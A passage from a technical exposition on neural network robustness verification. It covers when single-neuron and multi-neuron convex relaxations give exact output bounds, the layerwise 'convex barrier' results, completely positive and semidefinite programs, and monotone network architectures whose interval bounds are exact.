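This is 3/2 for the square (p = ∞) and about 1.21 for the disc (p = 2). It falls to 1 as p approaches 1, where the set becomes a diamond, so for p = 1 they rotate the function by 45° along with the square, which gives (x + |y|)/√2. The natural encoding of this rotated function has exact triangle bounds on every box but not on every diamond. So which functions are expressible depends on the shape of the input sets as well as on the relaxation.

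The proof also needs real-valued inputs, because it looks at arbitrarily small input regions, depending on the network, so it doesn't apply to the floating-point networks of Hwang and colleagues. It needs ReLUs because a network with a gate for the maximum of two numbers computes this function in one step, with exact interval bounds.

Another assumption is that the relaxation computes the intervals of the hidden neurons itself. On non-negative inputs, applying another ReLU to y + ReLU(x − y) does not change its value. If an exact solver supplied the interval for this last neuron, the output bounds would be exact, but only because the solver had already computed them.

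Finally, the theorem covers only relaxations that constrain each neuron's output using its scalar input alone. The third step of the chord argument fails for a constraint that involves y as well as x − y, because such a constraint can impose different bounds at (1, 1) and at the centre of the square.

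## Multi-neuron relaxations: how joint constraints make max exact

Single-neuron relaxations fail on max(x, y) because their constraints on ReLU(x − y) can involve x − y but not x and y separately. If the constraints can also involve x and y separately, the usual network y + ReLU(x − y) has exact bounds on every box. One such joint hull per layer is enough for every convex piecewise linear function in any number of variables.

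### The hull over both inputs

Let c = ReLU(x − y), with x and y in [0, 1]. Two upper bounds on c follow directly from the ranges of the inputs:

- c ≤ x, because x − y is at most x when y ≥ 0, and 0 is at most x too;
- c ≤ 1 − y, because x − y is at most 1 − y when x ≤ 1, and 0 is at most 1 − y too.

The second inequality gives y + c ≤ 1, which is the true maximum of max(x, y) on the unit square.

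The triangle relaxation's upper bound, (x − y + 1)/2, is the average of x and 1 − y, so it is never below the smaller of the two. All three are equal on the line x + y = 1 and furthest apart at (0, 0) and (1, 1). At (1, 1), the triangle allows c = 1/2, but the inequality c ≤ 1 − y forces c to be 0.

Together with c ≥ 0 and c ≥ x − y, the two inequalities describe the convex hull of all points (x, y, c) that the neuron can produce. The hull is a tetrahedron with corners (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0). Its volume is 1/6, half that of the set the triangle relaxation allows.

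The inequalities differ for other boxes, but the bounds remain exact. Every point of the hull is a weighted average of points on the graph. The output y + c is linear in x, y and c, so its value there is the same weighted average of true outputs and can't lie outside the true range. On [0, 1] × [0, 1/2], for example, the triangle upper bound was 7/6, but the hull satisfies c ≤ (x + 1)/2 − y, so y + c ≤ (x + 1)/2 ≤ 1.

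### Which variables share a constraint

Not every relaxation that treats neurons jointly allows a constraint on c, x and y together. Singh, Ganvir and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, introduced k-ReLU, which takes the hull of up to k unstable neurons with their own inputs. In their example, two neurons receive v = x + y and w = x − y, with x and y in [−1, 1]. Since |v| + |w| ≤ 2 and 2 ReLU(v) − v = |v|, the outputs p = ReLU(v) and q = ReLU(w) satisfy

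2p + 2q − v − w ≤ 2.

The triangle relaxation has no such constraint, and its upper bound for p + 2q is 5. With the constraint, the bound is 4, which is exact. The gain comes entirely from the relation between v and w. If they varied independently, the joint hull would be the product of the two triangles.

In y + ReLU(x − y), only one neuron is unstable, so k-ReLU reduces to the triangle relaxation and gives 3/2 for every k. The chord argument against the triangle relaxation also rules out other encodings of max(x, y). Take a small square of side s around a point of the diagonal. For each group of unstable neurons, the hull contains the segment between their joint inputs and outputs at x − y = −s and at x − y = s, so k-ReLU allows every point on that segment. The error of s/2 remains, so max(x, y) is not expressible under k-ReLU for any k.

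The relaxation M_k of Mao and colleagues also includes the inputs of stable neurons. In their version of the max network, a stable neuron carries y, so the layer's inputs are a = x − y and b = y. M₁ takes the hull over a, b and c, which gives c ≤ a + b and c ≤ 1 − b, the same inequalities as c ≤ x and c ≤ 1 − y.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* tightens the single-neuron relaxation with a closely related hull, taken over one neuron's output and the inputs to its affine map, each with its own interval. The neuron here includes the affine map, so for y + ReLU(x − y) its inputs are x and y, and the relaxation is exact. The impossibility theorem of Baader and colleagues doesn't cover this relaxation because it treats a neuron as the ReLU alone.

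The convex relaxation barrier depends on the same choice. Salman and colleagues prove that the best relaxation of one non-linear neuron is the convex hull of its graph, and their proof covers neurons with vector inputs. If ReLU(x − y) is treated as a single neuron with inputs x and y, this hull is the tetrahedron.

The table compares the relaxations on the max network and on the earlier encoding of the zero function. For the zero function, a constraint has to contain both outputs.

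| Relaxation | Variables in one constraint | y + ReLU(x − y) on [0, 1]² | ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) on [−1, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | one output and its scalar input | [0, 3/2] | [−1/2, 1/2] |
| 2-ReLU | two unstable neurons' outputs and scalar inputs | [0, 3/2] | [0, 0] |
| Tightened single-neuron | one output and the variables in its affine map | [0, 1] | [−1/2, 1/2] |
| M₁ | one output and all inputs of the layer | [0, 1] | [−1/2, 1/2] |
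| M₂ | two outputs and all inputs of the layer | [0, 1] | [0, 0] |

### The maximum of d numbers

A network can compute the maximum of more than two numbers by keeping a running maximum u. Each hidden layer takes in one new number x and updates u to x + ReLU(u − x), while stable neurons pass the remaining numbers to later layers. Mao and colleagues use this network to show that M₁ bounds the maximum of d numbers exactly on the unit cube.

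The bounds are also exact on every smaller box. If u lies in [L, U] and x lies in [l, h], the larger of the two lies between max(L, l) and max(U, h). The updated value is linear in the layer's inputs and the ReLU's output, so taking the hull doesn't loosen these bounds. If [L, U] was the true range of the running maximum, the new interval is the true range of the updated maximum.

Each update needs four inequalities, so the nine updates for the maximum of ten numbers need 36. A search that splits neurons has 2⁹ = 512 subproblems for the same maximum.

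Whether M₁ is exact still depends on how the network is arranged. M₁ allows one joint hull per layer, but a network that computes the max of four numbers by taking pairwise maxima in rounds has two unstable neurons in its first layer. One of them gets only the triangle relaxation, so the bound on the unit cube is again 3/2, while M₂ is exact for this network.

The tightened single-neuron relaxation has a different problem. If x₂ + c₁ is the maximum of the first two numbers, the next neuron computes ReLU(x₂ + c₁ − x₃). The relaxation forms this neuron's hull over a cube of values for x₂, c₁ and x₃, without the constraint that x₂ + c₁ is at most 1. At the input (1, 1/2, 1), it allows an output of 3/2. Passing x₂ + c₁ through a stable neuron first gives the running maximum its own interval, [0, 1], and makes the bounds exact.

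### Convex functions of several variables

Every convex piecewise linear function is a maximum of affine functions, but these share their inputs, so they don't vary independently like the numbers above. M₁ can still bound such a function exactly on every box if each layer also carries the original inputs x in stable neurons. The network updates the running maximum u(x) with one affine function a(x) per layer. After each update, the relaxation allows exactly the convex hull of the graph of the running maximum:

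1. Suppose this holds before an update, and let (x, t) be an allowed point. It is a weighted average of graph points (xᵢ, u(xᵢ)).
2. The update turns t into max(t, a(x)). Since u is convex, t is at least u(x), so the new value is at least the new running maximum at x.
3. The maximum of t and a(x) is a convex function of t and x. The new value is therefore at most the weighted average of the new running maximum at the points xᵢ.
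4. The new point thus lies on a vertical segment from the new graph to a point of its hull, and so belongs to the hull. M₁ takes the convex hull of all such points, which adds nothing more.

The bounds on the final output are therefore exact. One joint hull per layer is enough to express all convex functions of any number of variables, while no single-neuron relaxation can express all convex functions of two variables. The same holds for concave functions, with the signs reversed.

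For functions that are neither convex nor concave, M₁ can still give an exact lower bound, which is all that a robustness proof needs. Every piecewise linear function f is a minimum of convex functions g₁, …, gₘ, each a maximum of affine functions. The network first computes the gⱼ, then takes their minimum two at a time. For each ReLU with input v and output c, the constraints c ≥ 0 and c ≥ v are enough to keep the relaxed value of gⱼ at or above gⱼ(x). The joint hulls in the later layers then keep the output at or above the smallest of these relaxed values, so the lower bound is the true minimum of f on every box. Swapping minima and maxima gives another network with an exact upper bound.

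Either network may be enormous, and this argument doesn't give a single network for which both bounds are exact. Mao and colleagues' theorem for all piecewise linear functions does, but only for one input polytope fixed in advance.

### One hidden layer for functions of one variable

For functions of one variable, Baader and colleagues prove that a single hidden layer is enough if the relaxation treats all its neurons jointly. Let f have kinks at x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, and write it as

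f(x) = b + ax + Σ gᵢ ReLU(x − xᵢ),

where gᵢ is the change of slope at xᵢ and may have either sign. The joint relaxation takes the convex hull of the points (x, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁), with rᵢ = ReLU(x − xᵢ). The output is linear in these coordinates, so its range over the hull is its true range, as for max(x, y). This argument works for any number of inputs, but with several inputs not every piecewise linear function has an encoding with one hidden layer.

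DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation can already express all functions of one variable, but the construction above used three hidden layers. Joint constraints make the simplest encoding exact. For the tent r₁ − 2r₂ + r₃ on [−2, 2], with kinks at −1, 0 and 1, the triangle relaxation gives [−1, 2]. The joint hull has only five inequalities:

- r₃ ≥ 0;
- r₂ − 2r₃ ≥ 0;
- r₁ − 2r₂ + r₃ ≥ 0;
- x + 2 − 2r₁ + r₂ ≥ 0;
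- r₁ − x − 1 ≥ 0.

The third inequality directly requires the tent to be non-negative. The five left-hand sides always add up to 1, so none can exceed 1, and the bounds are [0, 1].

The hull is simple because the points (x, r₁, r₂, r₃) form a path with five corners in four dimensions, and the hull of this path is a simplex, the higher-dimensional analogue of a tetrahedron. In general, the hull for m unstable neurons of this form is described by m + 2 inequalities, fewer than the triangle relaxation's 3m when m is at least 2.

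### The cost of joint hulls

With more inputs, even one neuron's hull can be huge. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* proves that the hull of an unstable neuron with d inputs, ranging over a box, has at least d upper inequalities and at most

⌈d/2⌉ · C(d, ⌈d/2⌉),

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k of d items. The maximum is 2 for two inputs, 1,260 for ten and about 5 × 10³⁰ for a hundred.

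A verifier doesn't have to list them all. It can solve the triangle relaxation's linear program, find the inequality that the solution violates most, add it and solve again. Finding this inequality takes time proportional to d. A faster variant runs DeepPoly and replaces the upper line of a neuron with a violated joint inequality. The paper compares these methods on the first 1,000 test images for a digit classifier with six layers of 100 neurons, at ε = 0.026:

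| Method | Images verified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 | 0.7 |
| DeepPoly with joint inequalities | 279 | 8.7 |
| Triangle relaxation, linear program | 201 | 50.5 |
| Linear program with joint inequalities | 429 | 136.7 |

The faster variant verified more images than the full triangle relaxation on six of the seven networks tested. On this network, an attack found no adversarial example for 842 images, so even the best method left up to 413 robust images unverified.

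When a hull covers several outputs jointly, the number of on/off combinations is a second source of growth. A layer with n unstable neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations, and the best relaxation is the convex hull of the corresponding sets. For 200 neurons, there are up to about 10⁶⁰ sets. Splitting the neurons into 100 pairs leaves at most four sets per pair. To compute a group's hull, k-ReLU lists the corners of each set and converts the combined list back into inequalities, as *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) explains.

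Practical tools approximate at several points. Singh and colleagues bound only sums of a group's inputs with coefficients −1, 0 and 1, instead of computing the exact set of inputs the group can receive. This gives 8 constraints for a pair and 26 for a group of three. For larger groups, they combine the hulls of smaller subgroups. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) approximates the hulls themselves and verifies up to 14% more images than earlier work on ReLU networks.

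Even small groups can tighten the bounds considerably. On a digit classifier with nine layers of 200 neurons, Singh and colleagues measured the volume of the box that bounds the outputs. It fell from 4.5 × 10¹⁴ when each neuron was relaxed separately to 5.1 × 10⁷ with pairs and 3.0 × 10⁵ with groups of three. The box has ten dimensions, so its typical width fell by less, from about 29 to 5.9 and 3.5.

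Larger perturbations make more neurons unstable, and 1,000 unstable neurons in a layer form almost 500,000 pairs. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* that branch and bound and added cutting planes also typically become less effective as the perturbation radius grows, partly because there are more unstable neurons.

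In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) therefore add joint constraints for only two or three neurons, all from one layer. They choose the neurons with a heuristic that estimates how much each neuron's relaxation loosens the output bounds. Each family of constraints for d neurons contains 3^d − 2d − 1 constraints, which is 4 for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. The verifier uses these constraints only before its search begins, then switches to DeepPoly.

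They tested this on 344 robustness queries for digit classifiers, most of them with leaky ReLUs, which have a small positive slope below 0 instead of being flat there. With a limit of 14,100 seconds per query, the verifier solved 202 queries with DeepPoly alone, 301 with the selected neurons, and only 94 with joint constraints for nearly all neurons. The average times, counting only the queries each version solved, were 751, 619 and 4,622 seconds. For the network with eight layers of 100 leaky ReLUs, the three versions solved 33, 98 and 0 of 100 queries. The version with joint constraints for nearly all neurons did best on only one network, which combined ReLUs with products and a softmax. It solved all 36 queries for that network, compared with 29 with the selected neurons and 10 with DeepPoly alone.

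## Why no partial convex relaxation is exact for every given network

One joint hull per layer is enough to express every convex piecewise linear function, but a verifier has to work on the network it is given. Mao and colleagues prove that even P1, the tightest layerwise relaxation, gives inexact bounds for some networks with two hidden layers. Relaxations whose constraints span a fixed fraction of the layers are also inexact for some networks, whatever the fraction, as long as it is below 1. They call this the "universal convex barrier".

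### A network with one input

Let x range over [−1, 1]. The first hidden layer computes u₁ = ReLU(x + 1) and u₂ = ReLU(x), and the rest of the network computes

|u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1/2|,

with two ReLUs for each absolute value. As x rises from −1 to 1, the pair (u₁, u₂) moves in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 0), then turns and moves to (2, 1). The output falls from 3/2 to 1/2 at x = 0, stays there until x = 1/2, and rises back to 3/2. Its true range is [1/2, 3/2].

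P1 replaces the bent path with its convex hull, the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). This triangle contains (1, 1/2), the midpoint between the path's ends, although no input produces that pair. Both absolute values are 0 there, so P1 returns a lower bound of 0. Its upper bound of 3/2 is exact, because the output is convex in u₁ and u₂ and so is largest at a corner of the triangle.

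The single-neuron triangle relaxation also gives [0, 3/2]. Only u₂ is unstable, and its input determines x, so joint constraints do not tighten the relaxation of the first layer.

Mao and colleagues illustrate the same effect with two inputs in [−1, 1] and two unstable neurons:

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 3x₂/2 − 1/2), u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 3x₂/2 − 1/2).

These neurons can produce every pair (u₁, u₂) in the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus a spike along each axis that reaches 2. The output is |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, and its true minimum is 1. Joint constraints help by limiting u₁ + u₂ to at most 2, while the triangle relaxation allows sums up to 2.8. But every convex set that contains both spikes also contains (1, 1), where the output is 0.

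### Why later layers can't repair the damage

The linear program for P1 contains the constraints of all layers at once, but the constraints on later layers cannot exclude the point (1, 1/2). Mao and colleagues prove a lemma showing that, under P1, constraints on later layers never shrink the set of values allowed at an earlier layer.

Let S be the set of values that P1 allows at some layer. By construction, P1's next constraints hold for the network's actual behaviour on all of S. If we start from any point of S and run the remaining layers exactly, the resulting values therefore satisfy every later constraint, so those constraints do not exclude any point of S.

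A further lemma turns this into a limit on the bounds. Split a network into a first part f₁ and a second part f₂, and let X be the input set. The set that P1 allows at the split is convex and contains f₁(X), so it contains the hull conv(f₁(X)). Each point of the hull survives, together with the output that f₂ gives it. Hence

- the lower bound is at most the minimum of f₂ over conv(f₁(X));
- the upper bound is at least the maximum of f₂ over conv(f₁(X)).

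To construct a counterexample, choose an f₁ whose outputs don't form a convex set, and an f₂ that has its minimum in the gap.

The argument depends on the constraints being layerwise. In the one-input example, u₁ = 1 forces x = 0, and the true output at x = 0 is 1/2. A constraint containing both x and the output could use this fact, but P1 has none.

### How large the error can be

Multiplying the output weights by 2T raises the true minimum of the one-input network to T, while the P1 lower bound stays at 0. For any other input polytope with more than one point, an affine map can first project the polytope onto a line and rescale the result to [−1, 1]. So for every such polytope and every T, some network has a P1 lower bound that is too low by at least T. Negating the output gives a network whose upper bound is too high by at least T.

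Scaling stretches the true range too, and the computed interval remains 3/2 times as wide. Mao and colleagues prove separately that this ratio can be arbitrarily large. A variant of an earlier example shows how. P1 is exact for ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which encodes the zero function in one hidden layer. Now compute the second copy one layer later:

ReLU(x) − ReLU(ReLU(x + 1) − 1).

This function is still 0 everywhere on [−1, 1]. In terms of the first hidden layer, it is u₂ − ReLU(u₁ − 1), which equals 1/2 at (u₁, u₂) = (1, 1/2), and P1 returns [0, 1/2]. Adding u₁/100 to the output gives a network for (x + 1)/100. Its true range is [0, 0.02], but P1 returns [0, 0.51], which is 25.5 times as wide. Replacing 1/100 with a smaller positive coefficient makes this ratio larger.

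(The published proof uses the hidden layer u₁ = ReLU(x), u₂ = ReLU(1 − x) and approximates a product that is supposed to be 0 at every pair the layer can produce. The product as printed, u₂(u₁ + u₂ − 1), equals 2 at x = −1. With u₁ as the first factor, the proof works.)

### Constraints that span several layers

Let P_r be the relaxation that takes the joint convex hull of every r consecutive layers, counting affine maps and ReLUs as separate layers. If r equals the network's depth L, P_r takes the convex hull of the whole network's graph and is exact. Mao and colleagues prove that a smaller r is not enough for every network, even if it grows in proportion to the depth. For any fraction α below 1 and any T, there is a network of some depth L on which P_r has an error of at least T when r is αL, rounded down.

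The proof separates the two parts of the network with layers that only copy u₁ and u₂. ReLU layers can do this because u₁ and u₂ are non-negative, so ReLU(u) = u for both. For α = 0.9, the proof's formula extends the one-input example from five layers to 60. Of these, 55 are copies, and each joint hull spans only 54 layers.

To show that the lower bound is still at most 0, assign values to all neurons as follows:

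1. Up to and including the last copy, give each neuron the average of its values in the runs from x = −1 and x = 1. All copies then hold (1, 1/2).
2. From there on, run the network exactly. The output is 0.

A constraint that ends at or before the last copy holds because its convex set contains both runs and therefore their average. A constraint that starts at u or one of its copies holds because its values form an exact run from an allowed point. Only a constraint that starts before u and ends after the last copy could exclude the assignment, and the copies make that distance too long for any constraint in the relaxation to cover.

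A relaxation can fail at any depth even if each constraint leaves out only one hidden layer, rather than a fixed fraction of them. Suppose the network has k hidden layers, where the first computes u₁ and u₂, the last computes the absolute values, and the k − 2 in between copy their inputs. If each constraint covers at most k − 1 consecutive hidden layers, none covers both the first and the last, so the same assignment satisfies them all.

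### Could a preprocessor delete the copies?

Even IBP shows that the copying neurons in these networks are stable, so a preprocessor can remove this padding by merging their affine maps, which recovers the network with two hidden layers. A relaxation that spans both layers is then exact. The theorem about deep networks is therefore weaker than it sounds as a warning about verifiers that simplify their networks first. The theorem about P1 is unaffected, since its counterexamples contain no padding.

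Deleting idle layers doesn't solve the general problem, though, because other neurons in those layers may compute something the network needs. More fundamentally, verification is coNP-hard, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time preprocessor followed by a polynomial-time relaxation can be exact on every network. A preprocessor with unlimited time could succeed, but only by computing the true bounds itself and clamping the output to them.

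The barrier theorems hold even if the relaxation has unlimited computing time and computes every convex hull exactly. It is still inexact for some networks because no constraint covers the whole network.

### Other activation functions

In the current version of their paper, Mao and colleagues show that the barrier for P1 holds for all continuous non-polynomial activations, because networks with such activations can approximate both parts of a counterexample closely enough to preserve the gap. They extend the result to constraints that span several layers only for activations they call admissible, which include the logistic sigmoid, tanh, arctan and softsign. Their conference poster states the barrier for every non-polynomial activation, which is more than the paper proves for constraints that span several layers.

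The proof for ReLUs is hard to extend to sigmoids because a sigmoid layer can't copy a value exactly. The proof needs the copied values to be both the average of two runs and the result of an exact run from that average, but with a curved activation these usually differ. An admissible activation σ is injective, meaning that it never maps two different inputs to the same output, and has two points a < b for which σ((a + b)/2) is the average of σ(a) and σ(b).

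For the sigmoid, we can use the points −1, 0 and 1, because their outputs, about 0.27, 0.5 and 0.73, are also evenly spaced. The padding layers place the two real runs at −1 and 1 and the false midpoint at 0, apply the sigmoid, and use an affine map to return the outputs to −1, 0 and 1. They can repeat this as often as needed. Injectivity ensures that the midpoint never coincides with a value that some real input produces.

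These layers change all the values in between nonlinearly, so a preprocessor can't simply delete them. The proof doesn't cover softplus, which is strictly convex and so has no suitable a and b, or GELU, which isn't injective.

### Networks, not functions

The one-input network computes a convex function, and

1/2 + ReLU(−x) + 2 ReLU(x − 1/2)

computes the same function on [−1, 1] with a single hidden layer. Both neurons open away from the minimum, so even DeepPoly-0 is exact for this encoding on every box. The failure of P1 comes from the way the first network computes the function. For max(x, y), by contrast, Baader and colleagues proved that the triangle relaxation fails on every encoding.

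The phrase "convex barrier" can mean that a relaxation is inexact on some networks, or that some functions have no exact encoding. Both limits apply to single-neuron relaxations, and Mao and colleagues extend only the first to joint constraints. Shmuel and Katz's claim that multi-neuron relaxation "bypasses the convex barrier" is right if the barrier is the best bound that single-neuron relaxations can give, but not if it means inexactness in general.

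The poster also concludes that the result is a reason not to give up efficiency for more precision than current methods offer. This doesn't follow, because the theorem guarantees that bad networks exist but doesn't establish how common they are. In one of the experiments described earlier, joint constraints more than doubled the number of verified images. The paper itself draws a more favourable conclusion and suggests using joint constraints inside branch and bound and in training.

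### An exact convex program for the whole network

A convex relaxation that treats the whole network at once can be exact. *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (Brown, Schmerling and colleagues, 2022) constructs a convex optimisation problem whose optimum is the true minimum of a ReLU network. The poster's summary that no convex relaxation can be a complete verifier is therefore too broad.

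They split the input v of each neuron into p = ReLU(v) and q = ReLU(−v). Then v = p − q, with p ≥ 0, q ≥ 0 and pq = 0, and only the last constraint is non-linear. The vector z contains the values p and q from all layers, the number 1 and some slack variables for inequalities. The matrix Z = zzᵀ contains all products of these entries. Since pq is an entry of Z, pq = 0 is linear in Z.

The set of matrices of the form zzᵀ isn't convex. Brown and colleagues therefore allow Z to be any *completely positive* matrix, which is a sum of terms zₖzₖᵀ where no zₖ has a negative entry. This set is convex, and the enlargement doesn't change the minimum:

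1. The entry of Z for pq is the sum of the products pₖqₖ. None of these is negative and they add up to 0, so each is 0, and every term satisfies the ReLU condition.
2. Any linear equation of the network has the form cᵀz = 0, with the entry 1 supplying the constant. The program requires each equation together with its square, which gives cᵀZc = 0. But cᵀZc is the sum of the squares (cᵀzₖ)², so every term satisfies the equation too.
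3. Each term that contributes to the output is therefore a real run of the network, up to scale, and the program's output is a weighted average of real outputs.

In the one-input example, averaging the runs from x = −1 and x = 1 still gives u = (1, 1/2), but the average of their outputs is 3/2, not 0. The completely positive program averages complete runs, whereas P1 averages the first layer's values and then feeds that average into the second part of the network.

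The program is exact and convex, but not easy to solve. Efficient convex optimisation needs an efficient test of whether a point lies in the feasible set, and *(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) points out that this test is NP-hard for completely positive matrices. An efficient algorithm for the program would also solve the verification problem. A mixed-integer program has the same difficulty in its on/off variables. P1 is also exact for every network with one hidden layer, because its joint hull then covers all the ReLUs, but computing its bounds is as hard as verifying the network.

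### Doubly non-negative relaxations

A tractable approximation replaces the completely positive matrices with *doubly non-negative* ones, which are positive semidefinite and have no negative entries. Z is then still a sum of terms zₖzₖᵀ, but the entries of zₖ can have any sign. Brown and colleagues note that the two kinds of matrix are the same up to size 4 × 4, but even small networks need larger ones. In those, pₖqₖ can be positive in one term and negative in another, so the sum can be 0 even though neither term is a real run.

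The resulting relaxation is a semidefinite program, which interior-point methods solve in polynomial time to any given precision. Its matrix contains products of neurons from any two layers, so the theorems of Mao and colleagues don't apply to it. But the relaxation can't be exact for every network unless P = NP, because even approximating a network's range is NP-hard.

Brown and colleagues tested the relaxation on 100 small random networks, each with two inputs and one hidden layer of ten neurons. It was often exact, and its median error was orders of magnitude smaller than those of earlier semidefinite relaxations. Without the condition that Z has no negative entries, the relative errors ranged from 243 to 51,000.

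Zhang and colleagues solve the relaxation faster by writing Z as YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns. On networks of the same shape, their solver found the exact minimum in 95% of queries. This figure reflects the solver more than the relaxation, which was exact in all but two instances. The two-column problem is no longer convex, so the solver can stop at a local optimum.

A network with one hidden layer is a weak test of the barrier, since P1 would also be exact on it. It is also easy to verify by other means, because ten neurons divide the input plane into at most 56 regions, and solving a pair of small linear programs for each region gives the exact range. The tests by Zhang and colleagues on random networks with several hidden layers of four neurons are more relevant, and the solver's bounds there were also within 0.0001 of the exact value in most instances.

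A local optimum may lie above the relaxation's true minimum, so it isn't a valid lower bound until a separate calculation certifies it. At present, this calculation requires solving a semidefinite program as large as the original relaxation. In a timing test with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons, solving the original relaxation directly ran out of memory. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the relaxation is exact as often on larger, trained networks.

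## Architectures whose bounds are exact or nearly exact by construction

A designer can choose an architecture that is easy to bound, for example by restricting the signs of the weights. IBP is exact on every box if no weight is negative, because every neuron is then lowest at the bottom corner of the box and highest at the top corner. This holds at any depth and for any non-decreasing activation function, but such networks can represent only a narrow class of functions.

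### Non-negative weights and the diagonal

Every ReLU encoding of max(x, y) must have a negative weight, since none has exact IBP bounds. A more direct argument uses the network's kinks. Suppose all weights are non-negative. Wherever a neuron's input is affine, it has the form ax + by + c with a, b ≥ 0. The neuron creates a kink where this expression is 0, along a horizontal, vertical or falling line with normal vector (a, b). Adding neurons can cancel kinks but never creates one in a new place. The kink of max(x, y) lies on the rising line x = y, whose normal vector is (1, −1), so no such network can produce it.

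Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025), in *On the Depth of Monotone ReLU Neural Networks and ICNNs*, give this argument and prove that approximation fails too. On the unit square, the average error stays above a fixed positive constant, however large the network is. For the worst error, a short calculation gives the constant. When y rises, neurons can switch on but not off, so the slope in x can only increase. Every such network F therefore satisfies

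F(1, 1) − F(0, 1) ≥ F(1, 0) − F(0, 0).

For max(x, y), the left side is 0 and the right side is 1, so F must be off by at least 1/4 at one of the four corners. The affine function (x + y)/2 + 1/4 is never off by more than 1/4 on the square, so F cannot have a smaller maximum error than this function, even with ReLUs.

The sign constraint also increases the depth needed to compute some functions. Let m₁ = ReLU(x₁) and mₙ = ReLU(xₙ + mₙ₋₁). Bakaev and colleagues prove that computing mₙ requires n hidden layers if the weights are non-negative, while two are enough if the weights are unrestricted.

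ReLU networks with non-negative weights compute only convex functions, which excludes even the step from 0 to 1. Adding a second activation, min(v, 0), lets them compute non-convex functions too. This activation is non-decreasing, so IBP stays exact. The step can then be written as 1 + min(ReLU(x) − 1, 0), which is the earlier encoding without negative weights.

The new activation still produces only kinks with non-negative normal vectors, so max(x, y) remains out of reach. It can now be approximated, however, by cutting the range [0, 1] into N levels of height h, as for |x|. With sₖ as the step for level k, the sum of

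min(h, sₖ(x) + sₖ(y))

over all levels differs from max(x, y) by at most h/2. An error arises only if x and y both stop partway up the same level. With 100 levels, the IBP bounds are within 0.005 of the true range of max(x, y) on every box in the unit square. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (2022) contains a general result of this kind for threshold units, which jump from 0 to 1. With non-negative weights, networks of depth 4 can approximate every monotone function, though they may need many more neurons than unrestricted networks.

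### Min and max gates

A gate that outputs the larger or smaller of two values is non-decreasing in both. For max(v, w), IBP takes the larger lower bound and the larger upper bound. A network that combines such gates with non-negative weights therefore still has exact bounds, and can compute max(x, y) with one gate.

These networks can compute every monotone piecewise linear function in any number of variables. Ovchinnikov (2018), in *Max-Min Representation of Piecewise Linear Functions*, proves that every piecewise linear function on a closed convex domain is a maximum of minima of its own affine pieces. Each piece agrees with the function on some region. If the function is non-decreasing, the piece has no negative slope there and, because it is affine, none anywhere else. So the affine maps satisfy the sign constraint, and the maxima and minima are gates.

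For example, the median of three numbers is

max(min(x, y), min(x, z), min(y, z)),

which is neither convex nor concave. With x in [0, 2], y in [1, 3] and z in [0, 1], the three minima have bounds [0, 2], [0, 1] and [0, 1]. IBP returns [0, 2], and the medians at the two corners are indeed 0 and 2. For complicated functions the formula can be long, because Ovchinnikov's proof uses one minimum for each region into which the hyperplanes between the pieces divide the domain.

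The impossibility for max(x, y) under single-neuron relaxations therefore comes from encoding the function with ReLUs that the relaxation treats separately. A verifier could keep the ReLU network but recognise the pattern w + ReLU(v − w) = max(v, w) and bound it as a single max gate. On the unit square, this gives [0, 1] for the usual network, while plain IBP gives [0, 2].

Gates also help with functions that are not monotone. The network max(ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)) computes |x|, and its IBP bounds are exact on every interval. On [−1/2, 1], for example, the two neurons have bounds [0, 1] and [0, 1/2], so the output has bounds [0, 1]. Mirman and colleagues proved that no ReLU network computes |x| with exact IBP bounds on every interval, but their proof relies on the fact that (1, 0), (0, 1) and their midpoint all have the same sum. It does not extend to max gates, because the maximum is 1 for both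 pairs but 1/2 at the midpoint.

This extends to every piecewise linear function of one variable. The construction cuts the function into slices at its kinks, as in the proof for DeepPoly-0, but builds each bump as the minimum of a rising and a falling step, and each slice as the maximum of its bumps. On an interval, a bump is lowest at one of the ends, and its minimum is the smaller of the rising step's value at the left end and the falling step's value at the right end, which is exactly the lower bound IBP computes. If the interval touches a bump's plateau, both steps reach their full height, so the upper bound is exact too. Since bumps in a slice don't overlap, taking their maximum loses no precision.

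### Differences of two monotone networks

Any piecewise linear function f is a difference of two monotone ones. If c is large enough, f(x) + c(x₁ + … + xₙ) is non-decreasing, and subtracting c(x₁ + … + xₙ) gives f back. Fingerhut and colleagues build this form into the architecture. Their mixed-monotone network is Φ = Φ₊ − Φ₋, where both subnetworks have non-negative weights. On a box with lowest corner l and highest corner u,

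Φ₊(l) − Φ₋(u) ≤ Φ(x) ≤ Φ₊(u) − Φ₋(l).

One forward pass at each corner gives all four values. IBP returns the same interval because it bounds each subnetwork exactly and then treats the two as independent.

How wide the interval is depends on how the network splits the function. Take f(x) = 1 − |x − 1| on [0, 2], which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0:

| Φ₊(x) | Φ₋(x) | Enclosure on [0, 2] | Width |
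|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 max(x − 1, 0) | [−2, 2] | 4 |
| min(x, 1) | max(x − 1, 0) | [−1, 1] | 2 |

The true range is [0, 1], with width 1. No split can give a width below 2, the total variation of f, by the theorem of Fingerhut and colleagues already mentioned for |x|. The proof is short. Between any two inputs, f changes by at most the increase of Φ₊ plus the increase of Φ₋, since neither function ever falls. Over all the rises and falls of f, these increases add up to at most

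(Φ₊(u) − Φ₊(l)) + (Φ₋(u) − Φ₋(l)),

which is the width of the enclosure.

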